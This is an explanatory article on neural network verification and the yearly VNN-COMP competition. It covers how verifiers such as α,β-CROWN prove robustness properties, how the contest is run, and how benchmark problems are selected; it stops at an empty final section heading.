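# What Neural Network Verification Competitions Show About Progress

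## What verifiers prove about neural networks and how the yearly competition works

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, or to find an input on which it does not. Researchers build verifiers because a network that performs well on average can still fail on inputs that differ only slightly from ones it handles correctly. Such failures matter most where networks help control vehicles, aircraft or power grids. Since 2020, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems, and its results are the main public evidence that the field is advancing.

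### What a proof covers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a network that classifies them receives 3,072 numbers. It returns ten scores, and the class with the highest score is its answer. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of problems in which each of the 3,072 values may move up or down by at most 1/255 of its range, a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For each photograph, a verifier has 100 seconds to determine whether any combination of such changes alters the network's answer.

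Testing cannot establish the claim. Even if each value could only stay the same or move one full step up or down, there would be up to 3^3072 images to try, a number with 1,466 digits, and the claim also covers every fractional change in between. An adversarial attack, which uses the network's own gradients to push an image towards a wrong answer, can disprove the claim but cannot prove it. The people who proposed this benchmark ran an attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, then discarded the photographs on which it succeeded. The question was still open for the remaining photographs because, as Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, an attack that finds nothing does not imply that the property holds. Another 2026 benchmark, SoundnessBench, deliberately includes planted failures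 that standard attacks have difficulty finding.

Brix and colleagues state the general problem with a network N, a set φ of allowed inputs and a set ψ of acceptable outputs. A property (or specification) is the claim that N(x) lies in ψ for every x in φ. For the photograph x with correct class t and permitted change ε, the two sets are:

φ = { x′ : no value of x′ differs from the same value of x by more than ε }

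ψ = { y : y_t > y_i for every other class i }

This kind of property, which requires a classifier to give the same answer after any small change to one given input, is called local robustness. A counterexample is an input in φ whose output falls outside ψ. Each tool in the contest tries to determine whether a counterexample exists and reports the result in terms borrowed from solvers for logical formulas. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that one exists, so the property fails, and "unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds. Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an unsat answer in the contest relies on the verifier's own reasoning being correct.

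A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it would settle every instance given enough time. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is complete for networks of ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero), according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry from 2026, first looks for a counterexample and then computes guaranteed limits on the outputs. It is incomplete because it returns "unknown" when those limits are too loose to prove the property. SobolBox, a one-person entry, samples inputs and sometimes answers "unsat" (meaning the property holds) based on the sample. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Even a complete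 verifier may need far longer than 100 seconds to settle an instance.

Local robustness is the most familiar property, but verifiers check others too. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part. The properties to verify are that the estimate moves in the right direction when an input changes, or that it stays in an expected range. In other benchmarks, verifiers check whether a network's predicted settings for a power grid can violate the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerated amount, or whether a database component's prediction error stays bounded.

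Researchers often say that a verifier "certifies" a network when they mean that it proves a property of the network. Regulatory certification, however, is the approval of a product by an authority. Collins Aerospace's engineers describe assessing a network's correctness and robustness as one crucial step towards such approval in aviation. A regulator also has to ask whether the chosen input set covers what happens in flight and whether the property is the right one to demand, and no verifier addresses either question. For example, proofs for 100 photographs do not cover a 101st, even if all of them succeed.

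### A contest year

The competition's two units are instances and benchmarks. An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that a proposer submits together.

The 2026 contest opened on 21 February, when *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited tool developers and benchmark proposers to register. The plan was to hold a rules meeting on 2 April, fix the rules by 1 May, collect new benchmarks by 8 May, vote on them by 29 May and receive finished tools by 30 June. Results were due at the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon in late July. The benchmark and tool deadlines tend to slip. According to the VNN-COMP news log for 2025, that year's benchmark vote was due to close on 2 June but opened on 10 June, and the tool deadline moved from 30 June to 14 July, about a week before the results were presented.

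Benchmark proposers do not have to enter a tool, and one of them, Collins Aerospace, did not. Proposers supply the networks, the properties and a time limit for each instance. VNN-COMP also requires them to supply a way of generating instances from a random seed, so that the final test differs from the examples teams have practised on. The time limits within one benchmark should add up to at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 instances of 3.6 minutes. However, two of the 2026 benchmarks have listed budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours. The tool teams then vote on which benchmarks should be scored. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and into the extended track if fewer do but at least one does. Each track has its own ranking.

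Teams submit their tools with scripts that install and run them automatically. The organisers' system rents a machine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), installs the tool and gives it one instance at a time, each consisting of a network file, a property file and a time limit. Teams choose among three machines of roughly equal price. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics chip (GPU); the other two have fewer processors and a GPU with 16 or 24 GB of memory. Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 ran on the 24 GB machine. Equal cost is a sensible basis for comparison, but it means no entrant can show what its method would do with a large cluster.

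*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of these machines at around three dollars an hour. At that rate, one run of a tool that used up every time limit in 2026, a total of 147.5 hours, would cost roughly $440. The cost has become a burden as more tools enter more benchmarks, and the organisers have published their evaluation software so that teams can do trial runs on their own servers.

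After the runs, the organisers convert answers into points, present the ranking and write a report. The 2025 report came out on 22 December, five months after the results. Competitors help write these reports. Tool teams describe their own tools, and six of the 2026 report's nine authors belong to teams that competed that year. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but the organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so an outsider can recompute the ranking.

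### Common file formats

The competition needs problems written in a form that every verifier can read. Since 2021 it has used ONNX, a widely used file format for trained networks, and VNN-LIB, a text format for properties. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe VNN-LIB as the de facto standard. The first version of VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general solvers that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once.

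A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the property itself. For the CIFAR-10 photograph, it would give a lower and an upper bound for each of the 3,072 inputs and require that at least one of the nine wrong classes score as high as the right one. If no input meets all these constraints, the answer is unsat, which means the network labels every image within the bounds correctly.

Version 1.0 was simple enough for every team to write its own reader, which became a problem. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) list the format's faults in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. It had no formal grammar, so tools came to accept incompatible variants. It did not specify whether numbers were exact or rounded as on a computer, and it could refer to only one network with one input and one output. Proposers altered their networks to work around what the format could not express. For a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, whose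 property relates the output to the input, they added a connection that copies the input into the output. The power-grid team built sines and cosines into its network because the property file could not express them. When a property involved several networks, people merged them into one file, but Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file.

Version 2.0, new in the 2026 contest, requires each file to declare its networks, their number types and their shapes before stating any constraint. A file can involve several networks, or several uses of the same one, and can refer to values inside a network. Its designers also gave the language a precise mathematical meaning in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs. However, ONNX has no formal definition of what a network file computes, so Roy and colleagues list what any such definition would have to supply. All regular benchmarks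 in 2026 came in both versions, and four of the six extended ones came only in the new version.

The formats made it practical for organisers to run every tool themselves, and they have also let others use the contest's problems outside it. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example in a commercial software package. It applies a verifier from the contest to the contest's property files for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

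### From 2020 to 2026

The first contest had no ranking. The VNN-COMP organisers called it "friendly" and wanted mainly to share and standardise problems. Teams used their own computers, with between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, so their running times were not comparable. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports the first ranking, which used common formats and rented machines. Automated submission followed in 2022. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of tools fell to seven in 2023 and that four of the fourteen benchmarks went unscored. The two scored tracks began in 2024, as reported in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix,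 Bak and colleagues, 2024).

| Year | Tools | Scored benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 (no ranking) |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 regular, 9 extended |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 regular, 6 extended |

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, but one withdrew during the evaluation. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues report eleven teams but rank thirteen tools. Stony Brook and Vanderbilt universities each entered two, which would explain the difference.

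The number of tools is a poor guide to the health of the field. Eighteen teams registered in 2022 but only eleven submitted a tool, and Brix and colleagues suspect that having to support so many kinds of benchmark deterred the rest. The jump in the number of tools in 2026 is also less significant than it looks. SuperSimple is a baseline, one of Vanderbilt's two entries is a successor to the other in a different programming language, and a third newcomer, Agate, was an early prototype that scored zero. The most surprising entry was Vibecheck, which came second. Its makers at Stony Brook produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

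### Three kinds of progress claim

People use the contest to support three sorts of claim about progress, and the simplest is that a tool won. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a group of American universities, won the prize for the highest score in 2021 (VNN-COMP, 2021) and has come first in every ranked contest since. The first year's contest was unranked, but SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, still announced that its two tools were "among the top-performing in several benchmarks". A win is good evidence of which entered tool was strongest under that year's rules, but not of progress, because there would still be a winner if every team resubmitted last year's program.

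Claims that verifiers solve more instances come closer to measuring progress. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. But SuperSimple, which does no case-splitting, solved 1,551, or 46%, and nearly a third of all the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers. Those classifiers are small even for this competition, with about 4,000 parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts).

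The third claim is that verifiers handle larger networks. The largest network in the contest had 855,600 parameters in 2020, about 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022. Brix and colleagues saw this growth as "driving and exemplifying progress in the field". The 138-million-parameter network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, is still the largest network for which the 2026 report gives a size. Its inclusion shows less progress than its parameter count suggests. Some of its properties let only a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change at once. The same review by Brix and colleagues lists networks of this size, under changes to the whole image, among the problems still to be solved.

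## How the leading verifiers work

Most top-ranked tools share one design. They search for a counterexample, and if they find none, they compute guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs. If those bounds are too loose to prove the property, they split the problem into cases and compute bounds for each one. Each step is meant to reduce the computation needed, because exact verification takes an extremely large amount in the worst case.

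### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, z). It is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. If we fix which units are active, the network becomes a single linear function, and a standard linear programming solver can quickly check whether the property holds. But n units allow up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network.

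Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly on every input, and finding one for any of these problems would yield fast algorithms for all of them. The proof translates 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

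Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ then becomes a single ReLU unit:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A clause has the value 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the values of all n clauses, and the verifier has to look for an input that makes the total n. Any such input satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every formula.

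One gap remains, because network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. The expression x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) closes it. On that range it equals zero only at 0 and 1, so the property can demand that it be zero for every input. (The circuit that Katz and colleagues print for this step also admits values such as 0.5, but the theorem survives the substitution.)

The theorem concerns the worst case, so we can infer little from it about typical problems. One contest benchmark consists of random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks in much this way. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all 100 of its instances in 2026.

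In practice, the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons. A neuron is unstable if its computed bounds leave open that it is active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others. A neuron that is always active or always inactive doesn't have to be split into cases. Twenty unstable neurons give about a million combinations, and each additional one doubles that number. Enlarging the set of allowed inputs makes more neurons unstable, which is why the same network can be easy to verify under tiny input changes and intractable under larger ones.

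Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extended a linear programming method to handle ReLU units and split on a unit only when it had to. Splitting on about 10% of the units often tightened the bounds enough to fix the state of all the others. One ACAS Xu property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations of ReLU states. The proofs still took four and a half days of computing, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more networks. In 2026 three contest tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, with time limits averaging under two minutes per instance.

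### Searching for a counterexample

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show each step of the modern recipe. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1,

and let the claim be that f(x) never exceeds 0.6. The function is zero up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1. The claim is therefore true, with a margin of 0.1. With one input anyone can see this from a graph, but with 3,072 inputs there is no graph to look at.

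A verifier usually begins with an attack, because if it finds a counterexample, no further work is needed. The attack is commonly projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that bring the output closer to violating the property. If a step leaves the set of allowed inputs, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed input. Starting from x = 0.2, it climbs to 0.5 and stops. Starting from x = −0.5, it doesn't move because the function is flat there, which is one reason attacks use many starting points. The highest value it can find is 0.5, so the claim is still neither proved nor refuted. If the claim had been f(x) ≤ 0.4, the attack would have refuted it.

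Verifiers find most of the contest's counterexamples with attacks. In the 2026 regular track, SuperSimple, the baseline without case-splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. But SuperSimple proved that the property held in only 544 instances, while α,β-CROWN did so in 1,982. Most of the sophistication in a leading verifier therefore goes into proving that properties hold.

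### Bounding all inputs at once

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's values, layer by layer. Its simplest form uses intervals. In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second unit receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The resulting upper bound on f is 1 − 2·0 = 1, which is too high to prove the claim. The bound is loose because this method treats the two units as independent. No input makes the first unit output 1 and the second output 0, since the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x to be at most 0.5.

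Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input. Suppose that a unit's incoming value z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, and never falls below any line through zero whose slope is between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

An upper limit on f needs an upper line for the first unit, which is (x + 1)/2. The second unit enters with a minus sign, so it needs a lower line, α(x − 0.5). Substituting both gives:

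f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum lies at an end of the range and equals |0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α. The same approach works with thousands of inputs. If each input may vary by ε around a central value, the maximum of a linear function is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. CROWN, the method the winning tool is based on, works backwards from the output, substituting lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It does the same for the units inside the network to find l and u, which their lines depend on.

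CROWN chooses the lower slope by a fixed rule: 0 if most of the unit's range is negative, and 1 otherwise. Here the rule selects α = 0, and the limit is 1, no better than with intervals. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes instead. As α grows from 0 to 0.25 the limit falls as 1 − α, and beyond 0.25 it rises as 3α, so the best slope gives 0.75. In a real network each unstable neuron has slopes of its own, and the verifier improves them together by gradient steps, much as in training. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop at any moment and still hold a guarantee. (This assumes exact arithmetic; rounding errors are a separate matter.)

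No choice of slope gives a bound below 0.75, and neither does any other method that relaxes the two units separately. At x = 0.5, the lines allow the first unit to output 0.75 while the second outputs 0, but the first unit actually outputs 0.5. To prove the claim, a verifier has to either split the problem into cases or use a fact about both units together.

On some benchmarks, these easily computed limits are nearly enough. In 2026, SuperSimple proved 120 instances of a malware-classification benchmark, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. The gap was much wider on other benchmarks. SuperSimple proved 54 instances on ACAS Xu, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN, and 161 on the small sentence classifiers, compared with 418. It proved none on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image networks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 respectively. Part of the gap may reflect hardware, because SuperSimple ran on the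 machine without a GPU, but α,β-CROWN also uses a technique that SuperSimple does not.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases until the bounds settle each one. Suppose the verifier splits the example at x = 0. When x is negative, both units are inactive and f is exactly 0. When x is positive, the first unit is active and outputs x, so f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5). Setting α = 0.5 cancels the x terms and leaves an upper bound of 0.5. The bounds in both cases are below 0.6, which proves the claim.

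The verifier could also have split on the second unit, at x = 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, the second unit is inactive and f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. But the quick formula for the maximum still covers the full range up to x = 1, so it returns 1. To take the restriction x ≤ 0.5 into account, β-CROWN adds the term β(0.5 − x), with β at least zero. This term is not negative when x ≤ 0.5, so the sum is still a valid upper limit for this case. At β = 0.5 the x cancels again and the limit falls to 0.75. The limit for the other case, x ≥ 0.5, is also 0.75, which is still above 0.6, so the verifier would have to split again.

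Choosing good splits matters more as networks grow, because the number of cases can double with every level of splitting. In their review of the first three contests, Brix and colleagues name this exponential growth as the obstacle to precise verification of even medium-sized image networks. Verifiers choose what kind of split to make and estimate which one will tighten the bounds most. Dividing the input range suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but is impractical for a photograph with thousands, so verifiers split on unstable neurons for image networks. An extension called GenBaB handles curved functions, such as the sigmoid or the softmax in language models, by splitting at points other than zero.

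A cutting plane offers a way to tighten the bounds without splitting. It is an extra linear inequality that every real input satisfies but that the relaxation violates. For the example, one such inequality is:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/3 + (2/3)·ReLU(x − 0.5)

This constraint holds for every x from −1 to 1 and rules out the impossible combination of 0.75 and 0. Using it in place of the first unit's upper line gives f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/3 − (4/3)·ReLU(x − 0.5). With a lower slope of 0.25 for the remaining unit, the upper bound on f(x) is 0.5 for all x, which proves the claim in one step.

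Useful cuts are hard to find in a network with thousands of units. α,β-CROWN incorporates GCP-CROWN, which can use cuts from a general optimisation solver. The 2024 contest report by Brix and colleagues lists a newer technique, BICCOS, among that year's additions to α,β-CROWN. BICCOS derives cuts from finished cases. If the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with, say, neuron 3 active and neuron 17 inactive, it can write an inequality that rules out that combination and apply it to all the other cases.

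### Why graphics chips matter

Thousands of open cases involve the same network and differ only in a few split constraints or input ranges, so a GPU can bound a whole batch of them at once using the same matrix multiplications that train and run neural networks. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report that α,β-CROWN worked through 7.2 million cases on ACAS Xu in 281 seconds, or about 25,000 a second. Reluplex averaged about four splits a second in 2017. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Reluplex did more exact work on each case and ran on older processors, but the leading tools have clearly given up some precision on each case to process many more of them.

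Zhou and colleagues measured that tradeoff directly in the same paper. They needed to tighten bounds using linear constraints, which a conventional linear programming solver can do. They compared the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, with their own GPU routine. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and the GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds, with nearly the same average error.

### Clip-and-Verify

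Their routine fixes a weakness in the method described so far. Verifiers tend to compute the bounds of the units inside the network once, at the start, and keep using them after the problem has shrunk, because recomputing them all for each new case is slow. Zhou and colleagues put the time at up to ten seconds per case for one network with three intermediate layers.

The split at x = 0.5 failed in the example because the upper line (x + 1)/2 was still computed for x up to 1, even though x is at most 0.5 in the lower half. Clipping uses the constraint x ≤ 0.5 to shrink the input range to [−1, 0.5]. The first unit's upper line becomes (x + 1)/3, and the limit falls from 0.75 to 0.5. In the upper half, the range shrinks to [0.5, 1], where both units are always active and f(x) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. With clipping, one split is enough to prove the claim, whichever unit the verifier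 splits.

With many inputs, the allowed region is no longer a box once a constraint cuts through it. "Relaxed clipping" finds the smallest box that still contains the region and updates the inner bounds over that box, which took 0.3 seconds instead of ten in the case above. "Complete clipping" uses the exact constraints to tighten the bounds of selected units one at a time, which is more precise but takes more computation. Both methods get their constraints with almost no extra computation, because bounding and splitting already produce them.

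The technique was added to α,β-CROWN in time for the 2025 contest. The table shows how many properties α,β-CROWN proved on four image-classification benchmarks, with each addition tested on the same hardware. The last column gives Zhou and colleagues' upper limit on how many could be proved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
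| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 residual network | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

On CIFAR-100, the two additions together closed about a quarter of the gap to the limit. This progress is steady but modest, and it is good evidence that the algorithm improved, because only the algorithm changed between the columns.

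The paper's most striking figure, a 96% reduction in the number of cases, came with a much smaller reduction in running time. On that benchmark, which concerns the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each case took longer. The verifier proved the same 40 properties. On ACAS Xu, the number of cases fell by 79%, the time fell from 281 to 169 seconds, and the verifier proved one more property. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time, from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

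Clipping helped most on problems that take too long to solve in the contest. Zhou and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN three days to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 with complete clipping. For a still larger range, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

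### Rival methods

Other tools in the contest are based on star sets, including nnenum from Stony Brook University and NNV and n2v from Vanderbilt. A star set describes a region by a centre, a few directions and linear constraints on how far one may move along each direction. The tool can compute exactly how a linear layer transforms the set. If a ReLU unit is unstable on the set, the tool can split the set where the unit's input is zero and follow both parts. On the worked example, this produces three pieces, with boundaries at x = 0 and x = 0.5, and gives the exact range of f, from 0 to 0.5. An exact analysis can also return the complete set of counterexamples, which bound propagation does not. But the pieces multiply, so the tools switch to approximate stars when there are too many.

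Zonotopes omit the constraints, which makes them faster to compute with. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of directions, each with a coefficient that varies freely between −1 and 1, and its extent in any direction is a simple sum. PyRAT and the Technical University of Munich's CORA both use zonotopes. At an unstable unit, the usual construction encloses the ReLU function between two parallel lines. In the example, the second unit's lines have a slope of 0.25, so the resulting limit is 0.75, which is also the limit that α-CROWN, a related method, reaches after adjusting its slope.

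NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows techniques from solvers for logical formulas. It treats "neuron 3 is active" as a true-or-false statement, assigns truth values to such statements, and uses bounds on the network to check whether the assignments are compatible with a counterexample. When they are not, it identifies which assignments caused the conflict and records a clause that rules out that combination throughout the search. Reluplex already used a simpler form of this idea. If a contradiction after eight nested splits stems from the fifth, the verifier can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. BICCOS brings similar reasoning into bound propagation by turning finished cases into inequalities.

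In mixed-integer programming, a general solver handles the case distinctions. Each unstable unit gets a variable that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), and linear constraints tie the unit's output to that variable. The approach scales poorly on its own. When Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight simple ACAS Xu properties in 2017, it solved three in about a second each and reached the four-hour time limit on the other five. Judging by its logs, it was fast only on properties that required no case distinctions. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, but first computes tight bounds so that the solver has fewer and easier cases.

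Vibecheck, the AI-written tool that came second in 2026, combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, adjustable slopes and a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its makers describe as "maybe new".

### Has the contest found the best method?

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Brix and colleagues report that every team used only CPUs in 2020, but that by 2022 the top three all used GPUs and branch and bound.

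The shift to GPUs has been less direct since then. In 2024 the tools in second to fifth place (PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV) all ran on the machine without a GPU, and Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT came third on that machine in 2025. In 2026 the top eight tools all chose a GPU machine. This slightly overstates the change, because NNV uses the GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees and runs everything else on CPUs.

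One explanation is that the contest has found the best method. The strongest evidence is that α,β-CROWN had the highest score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, which range from aircraft advice to power grids. Competitors have also moved towards the method. The nnenum team added bounds similar to CROWN's, PyRAT's developers added splitting on neurons with GPU computation, and a new entry from the University of Kent, Bright, implements the same techniques from scratch. Researchers with their own approaches to defend would be unlikely to do this if the method had no real advantage.

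The other explanation is that the winning method suits the contest's particular problems and machines. Most instances allow each input to vary within a fixed range, so the maximum of a linear function can be computed in one line of arithmetic. Time limits are often between 20 seconds and a few minutes, so computing a rough bound a million times can work better than computing a precise one once. The most popular of the contest's machines has a GPU. Teams need only give a yes or no answer, and they get no extra credit if their tool can describe the whole set of counterexamples. They can also adjust their settings for each benchmark, which further favors whichever method already has the most people working on it. Even rival teams' move to this method fits either explanation, since they want to win the same contest.

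Results on small networks support this second explanation. In figures that Zhou and colleagues reprint from earlier contests, nnenum proved 139 ACAS Xu properties in 213 seconds without a GPU in 2021, and α,β-CROWN proved 138 in 281 seconds in 2024. In 2026, nnenum still solved every instance of two benchmarks with small networks, one on the wear of aircraft parts and one on simplified controllers, as did at least six other tools. The contest gives little reason to prefer one family of methods on such problems.

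On image networks with thousands of inputs and units, by contrast, the tools' results differ widely. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 127 and 125 properties on CIFAR-100 in 2026, while NeuralSAT, which uses clause learning, proved 104 and PyRAT proved 88. All four used a GPU, so hardware alone cannot explain the difference. The case for GPU bound propagation with branch and bound is therefore strong for large ReLU networks, simple input ranges and short time limits, and much weaker elsewhere. Semidefinite programming, for example, can capture how units depend on one another more tightly than separate lines do, but it takes much more computation. None of the thirteen tool descriptions from 2026 mentions it, so the rankings provide no evidence of how it would perform with a day per problem instead of two minutes.

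## How benchmark problems are chosen

Rankings of verifiers depend on which problems the contest includes. Researchers, companies and the competing teams propose problems, and the competing teams vote on them. Many proposers adjust the difficulty beforehand so that the problems separate one tool from another. This makes the contest more informative, but it also means that a result such as 94% of instances solved depends partly on how difficult the proposers chose to make the problems.

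### From proposal to vote

Anyone can propose a benchmark. Wooding's call for the 2026 contest offered proposers the chance to publish a paper about their benchmark in the symposium's proceedings, so they can earn some academic credit for the work.

Because a benchmark's total time is limited to six hours, proposers must choose between many short problems and a few long ones. In 2022, the α,β-CROWN team introduced a benchmark with networks for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and one for TinyImageNet, which has larger photographs in 200 classes. Its 98 images were allotted 200 to 300 seconds each, for a total of exactly six hours. The current version has 200 instances for CIFAR-100 alone, with 100 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu has a limit of 116 seconds per instance so that all 186 instances fit into six hours. The drone-stability proof that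 took α,β-CROWN 22 hours could not be a contest instance under this rule.

The random seed changes some benchmarks more than others. Collins Aerospace's script picks new points from a test set and defines properties around them, while ACAS Xu always consists of the same 186 problems.

Tool teams then vote, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it. VNN-COMP published the 2025 votes. Teams have a reason to vote for problems their tools can read and solve, but the vote also keeps the main ranking from depending on problems that few tools can attempt. In 2026, only six of the thirteen tools appeared in the extended ranking, and on one of its benchmarks only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved anything.

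The mix of true and false properties also affects what a benchmark measures. In three of the six extended benchmarks, every solved instance was a counterexample, so those benchmarks tested the tools' attacks and not their proofs. In four regular benchmarks, no tool found a counterexample.

### Filtering out easy and hopeless problems

Müller and colleagues describe how the α,β-CROWN team prepared its image benchmark in 2022, starting with the networks. Training purely for provable robustness gave inaccurate networks that simple interval bounds could verify, which the team thought "not ideal for competition purposes". Training only against attacks gave networks that verifiers could not handle, so the team mixed the two kinds of training.

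It then removed the images that the network misclassified, those for which a gradient attack with 20 restarts of 100 steps found an adversarial example, and those for which plain CROWN could already prove robustness. The table shows how much of each test set remained for three of the networks.

| Network | Correctly classified | Survived the attack | CROWN proved robust | Left for the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
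| CIFAR-100, medium | 54.57% | 40.42% | 29.08% | 11.34% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 53.24% | 39.31% | 29.89% | 9.42% |
| TinyImageNet | 35.04% | 21.85% | 13.51% | 8.34% |

On the medium network, the attack and plain CROWN together settle 79% of the correctly classified images. A verifier that solved half of the rest would score 50% on the benchmark but settle about 90% of all correctly classified images.

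The current CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks still exclude every instance that plain CROWN can prove. They keep some images with known counterexamples, about 18% for CIFAR-100, to help catch verifiers that wrongly declare a property proved. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances. This figure underestimates the share it would solve on these networks without the filter, which removed easy images, and probably greatly overestimates the share it would solve on networks trained without verification in mind. The share of instances solved applies to a limited range of difficulty, and CROWN determines one end of that range.

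The filter also helps explain why SuperSimple proved nothing on these two benchmarks. SuperSimple tries to prove each property with CROWN first and then with α-CROWN, and the proposers had already removed the images that CROWN could verify.

For the vision transformer benchmark (ViT), the same team removed images that a CROWN-like method easily verified and images for which a much stronger attack found counterexamples. Few false properties remain, so the team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

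Other proposers adjust the size of the permitted input change. For each image in OVAL21, a set of CIFAR-10 problems from 2021, the proposers searched for the smallest change at which simple bounds fail to prove robustness and the largest at which an attack still fails. They set the permitted change two thirds of the way from the lower value to the higher. If simple bounds failed from 2/255 and the attack failed up to 8/255, the instance would allow changes of up to 6/255.

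A traffic sign benchmark shows what can happen without such adjustments. Its proposers picked three random images for each of three networks and tried five sizes of change on each image. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the properties.

### Sampling by one tool's running time

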